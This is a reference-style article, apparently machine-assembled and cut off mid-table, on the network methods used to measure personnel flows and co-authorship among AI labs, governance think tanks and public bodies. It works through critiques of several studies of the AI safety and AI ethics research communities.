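# Personnel flows and co-authorship networks linking AI labs, governance think tanks and regulators

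## What is being mapped, and how is it measured?

The people who study and write rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly work for the companies that build it, for research groups outside government, or for public bodies. Many have worked for more than one of these, and many publish with people from another. Researchers describe these ties mainly with personnel flows and co-authorship networks. A personnel flow is the number of people who move from one kind of employer to another in a given period. A co-authorship network is a graph whose points are authors or institutions, with a line joining any two that have published together.

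An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A governance think tank is a research organisation outside government and the labs that studies how to govern AI. Examples are GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) in Britain, RAND in the United States, and IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy).

Public bodies need to be divided by their powers. A regulator, such as the European Commission's AI Office, has legal authority to enforce rules on companies. A government testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates models and does research but cannot compel a company to do anything. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an overview of these bodies, puts research and development first among the functions of the British and American institutes,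 and regulation first for the European office. A regulator too close to industry could let a breach pass, while a testing institute could compromise only its test results, research agenda and advice. Anyone tracing careers also has to allow for a change of names, because the British and American institutes both had "Safety" in their titles until 2025, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a chronology of the field.

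Close ties among these organisations have two competing explanations, scarce expertise and regulatory capture. Few people understand how the most advanced models work and fail, and most of them have worked at a lab or a specialised think tank, so a government that wants competent staff has to hire from there. Regulatory capture means that a public body serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. In cultural capture, this happens through shared background, status and assumptions, without bribes or promises of jobs.

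A single appointment can support both the scarcity account and the capture account. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies recruit from universities and think tanks for posts that need rare skills. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes a White House official who used the Act to bring in a former think tank colleague. Both had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and some critics called this a conflict of interest. The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group that takes the capture view, wants the next Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI firms out of its high-level posts, above all in AI policy and procurement. Scarcity and capture both predict dense ties, so finding dense ties does not show which explanation is right.

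### From author lists to a network

To build a co-authorship network, a program usually links every pair of names on each paper's author list. This method goes back to *Who is the best connected scientist?*, in which the physicist Newman applied it to four databases of papers from 1995 to 1999. Newman kept to a five-year window because people enter and leave a profession, and a longer window would mix several generations in one network.

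If every pair of co-authors is joined by a line, a paper with n authors produces n(n − 1)/2 lines, so two authors produce one line, five produce 10 and twenty-five produce 300. Those 300 pairs are unlikely to know each other as well as two people who wrote a paper by themselves. The longest author list in Newman's data, on a paper in high-energy physics, had 1,681 names. In the database covering both theory and experiment in that field, the average scientist had 173 collaborators in five years, and Newman doubted that anyone could know that many colleagues well.

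Newman gave each tie between co-authors a weight. Each pair of authors on a paper with n authors gets 1/(n − 1), as though every author split their time equally among the other n − 1, and the weights are summed over all the papers the pair has written together. Two people who share three papers, with four, two and three authors, therefore have a tie of weight 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6. *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks* (2011) explains that weights of this kind assume that small teams work together more closely than large ones, and that people who publish together repeatedly know each other better than occasional co-authors do.

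Newman's formula gives each co-author on an n-author paper a weight of 1/(n − 1). An author has n − 1 co-authors on that paper, so it adds exactly 1 to the author's total, whatever the value of n. The total therefore equals the number of papers the person has written with others. Some analysts use a gentler discount, 1/√(n − 1), under which each paper adds √(n − 1) to an author's total, so papers with more authors add more.

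| Authors on the paper | Added to each author's total, no weights | With 1/√(n − 1) | With Newman's 1/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 24 | 4.9 | 1 |

Under the square-root rule, co-authoring one 25-author paper counts almost as much as co-authoring five two-author papers. The rule reduces the dominance of long author lists but doesn't remove it. That matters in AI policy, where a long list may reflect a real collaboration or just many people willing to endorse a position.

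Institutions can also serve as the points. A line then joins two institutions when a paper has authors from both, and the analyst has to decide how much to count a paper whose authors come mostly from one of them. One option is to weight the line by the natural logarithm of one plus the product of the two author counts. Ten authors split five and five then produce a tie of 3.3, while a nine-to-one split produces 2.3. These lines can also mislead, because one person who lists both a think tank and a lab as affiliations connects the two even if nobody at either has worked with anyone at the other.

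### Position in the network

Analysts usually start by reporting the giant component, the largest set of points that can all reach one another along the lines. It is weak evidence of a single close community, because random graph theory predicts that a giant component will form even when lines fall at random, once they are dense enough. In most of Newman's databases, it held between 80 and 90% of all authors. Computer science was the lowest, at 57%, and Newman suspected gaps in the database more than gaps in the discipline. A field in which nearly all authors are connected therefore resembles physics or medicine, and the interesting questions are who keeps it connected and whether the groups inside it mix.

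Two measures of centrality address the first of these. Betweenness centrality counts how often a point lies on the shortest paths between other points. *Predicting Scientific Success Based on Coauthorship Networks* (2014) interprets it as a measure of how important a person is for transferring knowledge quickly, since removing them would lengthen the routes between everyone else. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with people who are themselves well linked. Each person's score is proportional to the sum of their co-authors' scores, and the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the table of links gives these scores. *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network* (2016), a study of physics education researchers, explains that in practice an author with ties to a few leading figures in the field outranks one with ties to many little-known researchers.

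Betweenness and eigenvector centrality can rank the same person at opposite ends. In a simple example, four researchers at a lab have all written with each other, and so have four in government. A ninth person, at a think tank, has written one paper with one member of each group. All 16 routes between the groups run through the ninth person, who therefore has the highest betweenness of the nine but also the lowest eigenvector score, about 0.63 times that of either co-author. Calling an organisation "central" means little without naming the measure, because betweenness identifies brokers and eigenvector centrality identifies members of the core.

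Betweenness is also sensitive to missing data. Newman found that, on average, 64% of the shortest paths from other scientists to a given author pass through a single collaborator, and another 17% through a second. If a dataset omits the one paper behind such a tie, those paths shift to someone else. This hardly matters in a network of thousands, but it can change the order of the top-ranked people in a policy field of a few hundred.

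### Do the groups mix?

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group, for example lab staff with lab staff. It is easy to misread because it depends on how large the groups are. If lab staff hold 80% of all link ends in a network and everyone else holds 20%, random pairing alone would make 68% of links same-group (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2).

Assortativity corrects for this. The formula comes from Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*:

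r = (observed same-group share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

An r of 0 matches what would be expected by chance, 1 means complete separation, and a negative value means that people link outside their group more often than expected by chance. If observed homophily in the imaginary network were 75%, r would be only (0.75 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.22. Newman's worked example uses a survey of heterosexual couples in San Francisco. Both partners came from the same racial or ethnic group in 73.7% of couples, compared with 30.8% expected by chance, which gives r = 0.621 and counts as strong separation.

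The correction for group size is a simple example of using a null model, a randomised version of a network that shows what pattern chance alone would produce. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice in sociology to 1938. Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings had asked 26 children at a New York training school for girls to name three preferred dining partners each. They then made seven random networks by hand, again with three choices per child, and looked for features of the real network that the random ones lacked. The most common null model today, the configuration model, keeps each point's number of links and randomises which points they connect. Another approach keeps the links and shuffles the group labels.

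An example from AI research shows why it helps to compare a network with shuffled versions of itself. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that the best-connected 1% of authors carried 58.0% of the shortest paths between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels and 38.3% with shuffled links. Any network with a few very prolific authors concentrates its paths, so only about five or twenty percentage points, depending on the comparison, need a special explanation.

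Whether a pattern in a network looks significant can depend on the choice of null model. *Random Graphs with Prescribed K-Core Sequences* (2021) examines a network of lawyers in which assortativity by gender was 0.12. This is about 2.5 standard deviations above chance under the configuration model, and most researchers would report it as a finding. But it is only 0.31 standard deviations above chance, which is negligible, under a model that instead preserves how deep each person is in the network's dense core.

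The way data are collected can bias studies of AI policy networks. Compilers often start with well-known papers and follow their authors' links outward, a method called snowball sampling. A network gathered this way tends to look connected. *A Nonparametric Significance Test for Sampled Networks* (2015) tested the configuration model on 1,000 such samples, each grown two steps out from 25 random starting points in a biological network. The model was a poor baseline for comparison because it does not account for the structure that the sampling creates.

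The second problem is that a single paper can create many co-authorship links at once. A paper by twenty employees of one lab adds 190 same-employer links, and a null model that shuffles links individually treats them as 190 separate choices of partner. The lab will then appear significantly insular, when the links may all come from one large project. A fairer test keeps papers whole and assigns authors to them at random. Using a random model that allowed for group papers, Newman attributed about half of the observed clustering (the tendency of people who share a co-author to have also written together) to papers with three or more authors.

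### Counting career moves

A table of career moves has a row for each kind of employer people leave and a column for each kind they join. The figures below are invented.

| From ↓ / To → | AI labs | Think tanks | Government | Elsewhere | Total leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 80 | 6 | 9 | 45 | 140 |
| Think tanks | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 40 |
| Government | 12 | 6 | 15 | 27 | 60 |
| Elsewhere | 78 | 20 | 24 | 38 | 160 |
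| Total joining | 180 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 400 |

The same number of moves can be more than chance predicts on one route and fewer on another. Suppose that in a market with 400 hires, 12 people move from think tanks to government and 12 move from government to AI labs. Government makes 60 of the hires, or 15%, so if the 40 people leaving think tanks were distributed in proportion to each sector's hiring, 6 would join government. Twelve do, so the ratio of observed to expected moves is 2. The labs make 45% of the hires, so 27 of the 60 people leaving government would be expected to join one. Only 12 do, which gives a ratio of 0.44.

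Labour economists use this ratio routinely. *Colocation of skill related suppliers* (2024) writes it as the flow from industry i to industry j, divided by (i's total outflow × j's total inflow ÷ all moves). *Modular structure in labour networks reveals skill basins* (O'Clery, Flaherty and Kinsella, 2019) uses the same kind of comparison to map the Irish economy, and treats much larger flows than expected between two industries as evidence that they need similar skills. A critic of the revolving door (the movement of staff in either direction between public bodies and the industry they oversee) might take an equally high ratio as a sign of capture, and the ratio itself is consistent with either interpretation.

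The ratio also depends on who is included in the table. If the invented data had 600 more engineers who moved from one lab to another, government's share of all hires would drop from 15% to 6%, the number of moves from think tanks to government expected by chance would fall to 2.4, and the ratio would rise from 2 to 5, even though moves out of think tanks had not changed. For questions about policy staff, the table should include only people who could plausibly have taken a policy job. A sensible alternative is the method Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, which takes the destinations of a sector's non-AI workers as the baseline for its AI workers. Here, that would mean comparing AI policy staff with people who work on, say, drug or banking policy, who also move often between government and industry.

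Many of the organisations at issue employ a few dozen people, and a high ratio is also more likely to arise by chance when the numbers are small. With 40 leavers, 12 or more would join government by chance about one time in 80. With ten leavers, of whom three join government, the ratio is still 2, but three or more would do so by chance almost one time in five.

Published counts often lack a denominator. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. The project searched for former officials at such companies, a category that includes chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies and venture capital firms with large AI holdings, and verified work histories against professional biographies and government records. The list is useful for identifying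 individual moves, but it gives no rate because it leaves out how many comparable officials left government and where the rest went. The group acknowledges that some may have been pushed out after the change of administration. A mass departure would raise the count at every kind of employer.

### What the records miss

Title pages are the easiest source to process in bulk, since each names the author's employer at about the time of publication, but they miss everyone who does not publish. *The many faces of mobility* (Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2018), which followed nearly 16 million authors, notes that a researcher who moves abroad and publishes nothing the next year cannot show up as a migrant that year. The gap is worse for AI policy than for science, because someone who leaves a think tank for a ministry may stop publishing, and the move then looks the same as leaving the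 field.

Double affiliations are a second weakness of title pages. Among the internationally mobile authors whom Robinson-Garcia and colleagues studied, 72.7% had added a second country while keeping their link to the first, so most "moves" were not departures. *The academic wanderer* (2021) points out that authors have no standard way of reporting several affiliations, and that an analyst who wants one location per person needs a rule for choosing it. The same problem arises with a visiting fellow who has posts at both a university and a think tank, and the choice of rule can make universities or think tanks look more central. Author counts also depend on how names are matched. Newman counted 1.5 million authors in a medical database when he distinguished people by all their initials, but 1.1 million when he used only the first.

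Online professional profiles, chiefly from LinkedIn, cover people who never write papers, including junior staff. Li and colleagues used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. People choose what to include in their profiles and when to update them, and officials in security-related posts have reasons to write little. Classifying the records loses further information. Li and colleagues identify AI jobs by keywords in titles and descriptions, and classify each move by the job that the person left. Under that rule, a move to a lab by an official with a general policy title would not count as an AI move, and the study covers only moves between firms in any case.

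An organisation's staff page is usually reliable about who holds a senior post today. Organisations remove people without comment when they leave, so a history requires archived copies, and large employers list few of their junior staff. The same person can also appear on several organisations' pages. The blog survey *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* found one name in a high position at four organisations. A program reading those pages would record four jobs, but the person had funded many safety groups and collected leadership or advisory roles in the process.

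Annual reports can supply publication lists, and *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship* took its network of 608 publications from seven years of one research centre's reports. They are less dependable on careers, because the organisation decides which former staff to mention and has an incentive to favour those who went somewhere impressive. Disclosure records, such as ethics filings and documents released under freedom-of-information laws, can reveal moves that nobody announced, including secondments, which are temporary postings that the home employer often pays for. The White House appointment that the Washington Examiner described came to light through such documents. But filings mostly cover senior officials, and released documents cover only what someone requested.

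People who move from a think tank to a lab, or from a lab to a testing institute, stay visible to anyone who watches the field, while those who become schoolteachers or join an insurance company disappear from nearly every source except their own profiles. Senior staff are also better recorded than their assistants, because their moves make news. Both gaps probably make the field look more closed than it is. Unannounced moves and unrecorded secondments have the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

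### No combined dataset

The obvious remedy is to link publication databases to databases of CVs, as *International Scientific Migration and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012) recommended for the study of scientists. No published study appears to have done this for AI governance across labs, think tanks and governments, so there is no systematic answer to questions such as whether people write together before one hires the other, or only afterwards.

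Several projects come close to mapping the links between AI labs, think tanks and regulators. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago working paper, links publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The method is right and the scale is large, but the paper compares universities with industry and follows people who publish research. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) connects about 60 named people to about 40 organisations, but it focuses on the leadership of commercial labs. Its graph also treats jobs, research collaborations and investments as the same kind of link, so a short path between two people might consist of an investment and a past job. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the Private-Sector AI Indicators cover research, patents and hiring at hundreds of companies, but with figures per company rather than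 per person; the dataset stopped receiving updates in May 2026.

Two broader collections include governments. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* tabulates 323 events and 129 actors between 2005 and mid-2026. The events are mostly foundings, grants and publications, not career moves, and its author warns that the counts for recent years are high partly because the search covered those years more thoroughly. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) has categories that would suit the purpose almost perfectly. Its actors include people, companies, nonprofits and government bodies, and the possible ties between them include employment, affiliation and regulation. Its entries come from web articles, so a junior analyst's move from a think tank to a ministry would appear only if somebody had written about it.

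## How closely connected are the authors of AI safety research?

Recent network studies find that safety researchers at labs, universities and nonprofits often write papers together, but much less often with people who work on AI ethics. These findings depend on which papers the analysts collected and how they labelled the authors. AI safety here means work on keeping advanced systems reliable and under human control, including work on catastrophic risks. AI ethics means work on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and lack of accountability, mostly in systems already in use.

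### Two hundred hand-picked papers

The closest thing to a map of where AI safety researchers work is *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), an online post by Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science at Columbia University. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They started with landmark papers and found more by searching for prominent researchers' work and following X and two online forums popular in the field, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They then checked the list against four sets of recommended readings, including a Harvard syllabus and a textbook by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

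More than 95% of the authors belong to the giant component, as do 347 of the 363 institutions (95.6%). Most of Newman's databases had lower figures, but a corpus that grows outward from well-known papers, like a snowball sample, tends to look connected. A thin sample of a large field tends to look fragmented, because it misses most of the papers that connect its authors. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) reports an AI network for 1998 to 2017 with 17,316 authors, of whom only 675, under 4%, are in the largest component. This roughly 25-fold difference between AI safety and AI is surely due partly to how the papers were sampled.

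Long author lists raise the figure further, and papers in the corpus average at least nine authors. The students give less weight to papers with many authors, using the square-root rule, which they mistakenly call Newman's weighting. This weakens ties without removing them, so it doesn't change the size of the giant component.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have more papers in the corpus than any other institution, but they rank well below elite universities in eigenvector centrality. The students conclude that the labs are insular. That fits the pattern, since a paper written only by one lab's staff adds to the lab's output without linking it to another institution.

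It also helps to explain why assortativity by type of institution is only 0.087, which seems to suggest the opposite. At that value, institutions that collaborate choose partners of their own type barely more often than chance would predict. Suppose a lab writes 40 papers alone and ten with universities. The calculation leaves out the 40 and includes only the ten, so the lab looks completely open to other sectors. Labs can therefore keep most of their work in-house while the network as a whole shows almost no separation by sector. The students report no null model for the 0.087, so it is unclear whether a value this small differs from chance.

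### Who holds the network together?

According to the students, authors with more than one affiliation across their papers do much of the connecting. These authors make up under 10% of the total but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Taken at face value, the two figures are incompatible, because 10% of the 1,815 authors is about 181 people, who could fill at most 40% of the roughly 454 places in the top quarter.

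This is probably because most authors have a betweenness of exactly zero. If someone has only one paper in the corpus, all of that person's co-authors are linked to one another, so no shortest path runs through that person. If more than three quarters of authors are in this position, the 75th percentile is zero, and the group above it contains only people who lie on a shortest path between two others. That group can have at most about 300 members if the published percentages are correct.

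The result is less striking because an author needs at least two papers in the corpus both to have different affiliations across papers and to have any betweenness. The two traits would therefore go together even if changing jobs did nothing to connect people. A fairer test would compare authors with several affiliations to authors with one affiliation and the same number of papers.

The students also found that most of these people are mid-career researchers who changed employers, while fewer are graduate students who published at a university and then took a first job elsewhere. Co-authorship and personnel flows therefore partly reflect the same events. When a professor joins a lab and keeps publishing with former colleagues, the move creates a co-authorship link between the university and the lab.

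### What readers objected to

The students asked for corrections, and several readers thought 200 papers too few. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. This reader guessed that adding the publication lists of similar programmes would bring the corpus to 400 or 500. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. ETO used a very broad definition and a machine classifier that makes mistakes, but the 200 papers would be a small and unusual selection even by a much stricter count.

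The same reader raised a problem with affiliations. Fellowship programmes draw mentors from labs and universities, and their fellows may list a graduate school as their affiliation. A fellow's project with a lab mentor would then appear as a collaboration between a university and a lab. This would make universities look more central than they are and lower assortativity by adding ties between sectors. The students accepted that the centrality of universities might be an artefact of this and said they would check how often it happened.

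Another commenter, josh l, objected that the corpus reflects what a few communities treat as canonical, and suggested studying citations as well. About 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is in the corpus. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects somebody's opinion. They had considered citations but found them hard to interpret, because older papers have had longer to collect them and a citation may express disagreement. They agreed that a larger, less selective corpus would be a useful check, but worried that choosing papers by keyword would misrepresent a field spread over several disciplines.

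They had also wanted a comparison with another field, such as research on making AI more capable, or blockchain mechanism design. Without one, nobody can tell whether safety research is unusually mixed or any young field with large industrial employers is just as mixed. They planned a follow-up with revised networks, but none appears to have been published.

The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", in which institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent. The network supports the claim that they exchange things, but it has no data on money or computing power, and a shared paper doesn't show which side gained legitimacy from it.

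### Safety authors and ethics authors

Roytburg and Miller studied whether AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard papers that matched a keyword but were about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The author network contains the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

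Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety keywords. A paper with a score of 1 is pure safety, one with a score of 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, are mixed. An author's label depends in the same way on all of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is a homophily of 83.1%, which they describe as more than four in five collaborations taking place between authors who focus exclusively on one field or the other. Safety authors have 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors have 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors.

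That description can't be right, because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51%, are mixed. The paper doesn't explain how the homophily figure treats them, but they were almost certainly sorted into safety or ethics, presumably by which way they leaned. The paper defines a pure safety author as one who has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author as one who has written only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have shared a paper in the corpus. If the calculation had left out the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%. The published percentages also fit a count with two groups rather than three, as the next calculation shows.

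With two groups, the published figures are enough to work out the assortativity. For every 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author, there must be:

- 100 × 73.5/26.5, or about 277, links between two safety authors
- 100 × 68.2/31.8, or about 214, links between two ethics authors

That makes 491 of the 591 links same-group, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure. The same method reproduces the overall homophily in every other row of the paper's results to within a tenth of a percentage point. Safety authors account for 55.3% of all link ends and ethics authors for 44.7%, so random pairing would make 50.6% of links same-group (0.553² + 0.447²). The assortativity is therefore (0.831 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506), or about 0.66, slightly higher than Newman's value for race among couples in San Francisco.

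### Why 0.66 is probably too high

The labels in this network come from the same papers as the links. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and makes both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. Some homophily would therefore appear even if people ignored field when choosing co-authors.

If every author wrote three papers, with each topic decided by a coin toss and co-authors chosen at random, co-authors' labels would still tend to match. Two people who shared a safety paper would each have a three in four chance of the safety label, since they would lean towards safety unless both of their other papers were about ethics. Their labels would match 62.5% of the time (9/16 + 1/16), which gives an assortativity of 0.25 in a field with no preferences. The effect shrinks as people write more papers, and it is too small to account for 83.1%. But neither of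 Roytburg and Miller's null models would detect it, because shuffling labels or links breaks the connection between an author's label and the papers that determined it. A test that kept each paper's co-authors together could detect it, as long as it recalculated the labels each time.

The mixed authors raise the question of whether the field divides into two groups at all. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that a simple split between ethics and safety misrepresents the debate. The data give this some support, since about 9% of authors with one paper are mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more. Part of this difference is automatic, because a single mixed paper makes an author mixed. Five papers drawn at random from the corpus would have a 39% chance of including at least one mixed paper. The keywords are also loose, because the safety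 list includes "testing" and "validation" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so a fairness paper that describes its validation could count as mixed.

### How fragile are the bridges?

When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected researchers, about 9% of the network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7% and the implied assortativity from 0.66 to 0.81. The people with the most collaborators therefore account for a disproportionately large share of the co-authorships between groups.

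Their stronger claim is that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a small elite. When 100 authors are removed, the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics that run through the top 1% of authors drops from 58.0% to zero, but it also drops to zero in both randomised networks. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so the removal probably took out everyone the measure was counting.

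The results for the top 5% are more informative.

| Share of safety–ethics paths through the top 5% of authors | Nobody removed | 200 authors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | 88.1% | 50.8% |
| Labels shuffled | 86.4% | 47.5% |
| Links shuffled | 77.0% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the random ones, but in the table it falls about as fast as with shuffled labels and much more slowly than with shuffled links. In their abstract, they also attribute more than 85% of the bridging to 5% of papers, but the corresponding figure in the results is for 5% of authors.

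Distances between the fields are only slightly longer than distances within them. Of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for two safety authors and 15.0% for two ethics authors. An ethics author is therefore a little more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author, so the ethics side looks more like a scattered community than a closed one, at least at these conferences. At seven steps, the gap between cross-field and same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

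The corpus is limited for readers interested in policy because it leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, which include most of what governance think tanks publish and much of what labs publish. The separation it measures is therefore between academic authors at academic venues. The corpus also lacks the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences.

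### Do the two fields read each other?

Researchers who never write together may still respond to each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looks for this in the texts of 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers are the full output of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, and the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from 35 labs, research groups and individual researchers. The study assigns each paper to a field by its source, which avoids the circular labelling that affects the co-authorship figures.

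A language model scored each AI safety and AI ethics paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it integrates the concerns of both. Of all the papers, 95.4% scored below 3 on both scales and were classed as disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 place the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 try to connect them, and 32 attack the other field's position, 26 of them from the ethics side.

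"Disengagement" is a harsh term for what the model measured. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on making robots explore safely will be classed as disengaged just because it had no reason to discuss ethics. The scoring is also uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. Only 100 of the 272 were a random sample of disengaged papers, which is a small sample for ruling out missed engagement among more than 3,300.

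Even so, so little engagement is hard to attribute to scoring errors, and the two fields do share subjects, including interpretability, the validity of benchmarks and weak governance. They engage with each other most often on whose values an AI system should follow. Moral reasoning comes up in about 31% of the 59 papers that connect the fields, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 covers technical work on robustness, although a fifth of disengaged papers do.

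### A few institutions produce much of the research

Output is more concentrated than authorship networks alone suggest. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Its dataset has 9,439 papers on generative AI, of which 1,178 concern safety and reliability. It divides credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of the four authors gets credit for half the paper and half its citations.

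| All generative AI research, after dividing credit | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic alone | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind has more papers. A corpus of famous papers, like the one the Columbia students assembled, will therefore contain a larger share of lab work than a corpus of all papers.

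Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit a paper by OpenAI staff with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's citation total by nearly three quarters. They also chose the eleven institutions in advance, so their figures compare large producers with one another but can't show their share of the whole field. In ETO's much broader count, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety-related articles, and Tsinghua University in Beijing came fifth.

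In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and the universities, and add that researchers constantly move between the two. The low co-authorship seems to contradict the open network of the 200-paper study. Part of the difference comes from in-house papers, which Strauss and colleagues count but which add no links to the 200-paper study's network. Another part comes from a rule that gives each author one affiliation. If a researcher has posts at both Stanford and Google, only one counts, and the link between them disappears. The Columbia students concluded that people with several affiliations connect the field, so this rule will make it look more divided.

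The footnote gives no number, but the authorship adjustment allows a rough estimate. The five companies contributed to 2,157 generative AI papers. Dividing the credit for shared papers reduces this to 1,527, so about 29% of the authorship belonged to people outside the five. For the six universities, the outside share was about 41%, which makes the labs look more self-contained than the universities.

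### Open between employers, closed between schools of thought

Researchers can co-author freely across employers while rarely writing with people whose outlook differs from their own. If two schools of thought each had ten people at labs and ten at universities, and everyone chose co-authors only from their own school but without regard to employer, assortativity would be about 0 by employer and 1 by school. This pattern requires both schools to have members in both sectors, because if one school worked entirely at labs and the other entirely at universities, the division by outlook would also be a division by employer.

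The real studies don't quite establish this pattern, because they cover different people. The 200-paper corpus consists of core safety papers, so its low assortativity mostly reflects mixing within one of the two schools. Nobody has published an assortativity figure for employers that covers both safety and ethics. The two existing assortativity values were also calculated differently at almost every step.

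| | 0.087 | About 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | *What holds AI safety together?* | Roytburg and Miller |
| Points in the network | Institutions | Authors with two or more papers |
| Groups | Types of institution | Safety or ethics |
| Source of the group label | The kind of organisation | Keywords in the author's own papers |
| Papers by a single institution | Add no links | Link every pair of authors |
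| Corpus | 200 hand-picked papers | 6,442 conference papers |

Two of these differences widen the gap between the figures. Leaving out in-house papers lowers the value for employers, and labelling authors by their own papers raises the value for schools of thought. The true gap is probably smaller than the one between 0.087 and 0.66, but the silence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found makes it unlikely that the division between safety and ethics is only an artefact.

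Scarce expertise and cultural capture could both be consistent with a safety community that spans employers. The community's distance from AI ethics matters more to the capture explanation, because members would rarely work with co-authors who start from different assumptions.

It is less clear whether people who write about regulation belong with safety or ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller include "AI governance" and "AI regulation" in their ethics keywords, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include GovAI, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute among the sources of their safety papers. A RAND paper on rules for AI labs could therefore count as ethics in the first study and safety in the second, so neither study shows which group AI policy researchers write with.

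## Which institutions wrote the papers that proposed rules for frontier AI?

Author lists on individual policy papers show more directly who writes about regulation with whom. Five well-known papers from 2020 to 2025 have 131 names on their title pages, counting repeats. Of these, 74 are people at OpenAI, Google, Oxford, Cambridge and GovAI. No author lists a public body as an employer.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended ways for outsiders to check developers' claims about their systems, such as third-party audits and shared incident records. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), both on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, appeared within about two months of each other. *Computing Power and the Governance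 of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) examined how governments could monitor and steer AI development through the chips it needs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed shared technical systems for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks themselves, including agent IDs and ways of undoing agents' actions. It mainly addresses researchers and developers, so it proposes rules only in a loose sense.

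**This reference's own count, from the title pages**

| Paper | Authors | Institutions listed | Labs | Think tanks | Universities | Public bodies | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | 59 | 30 | 15 | 6 | 35 | 0 | 3 |
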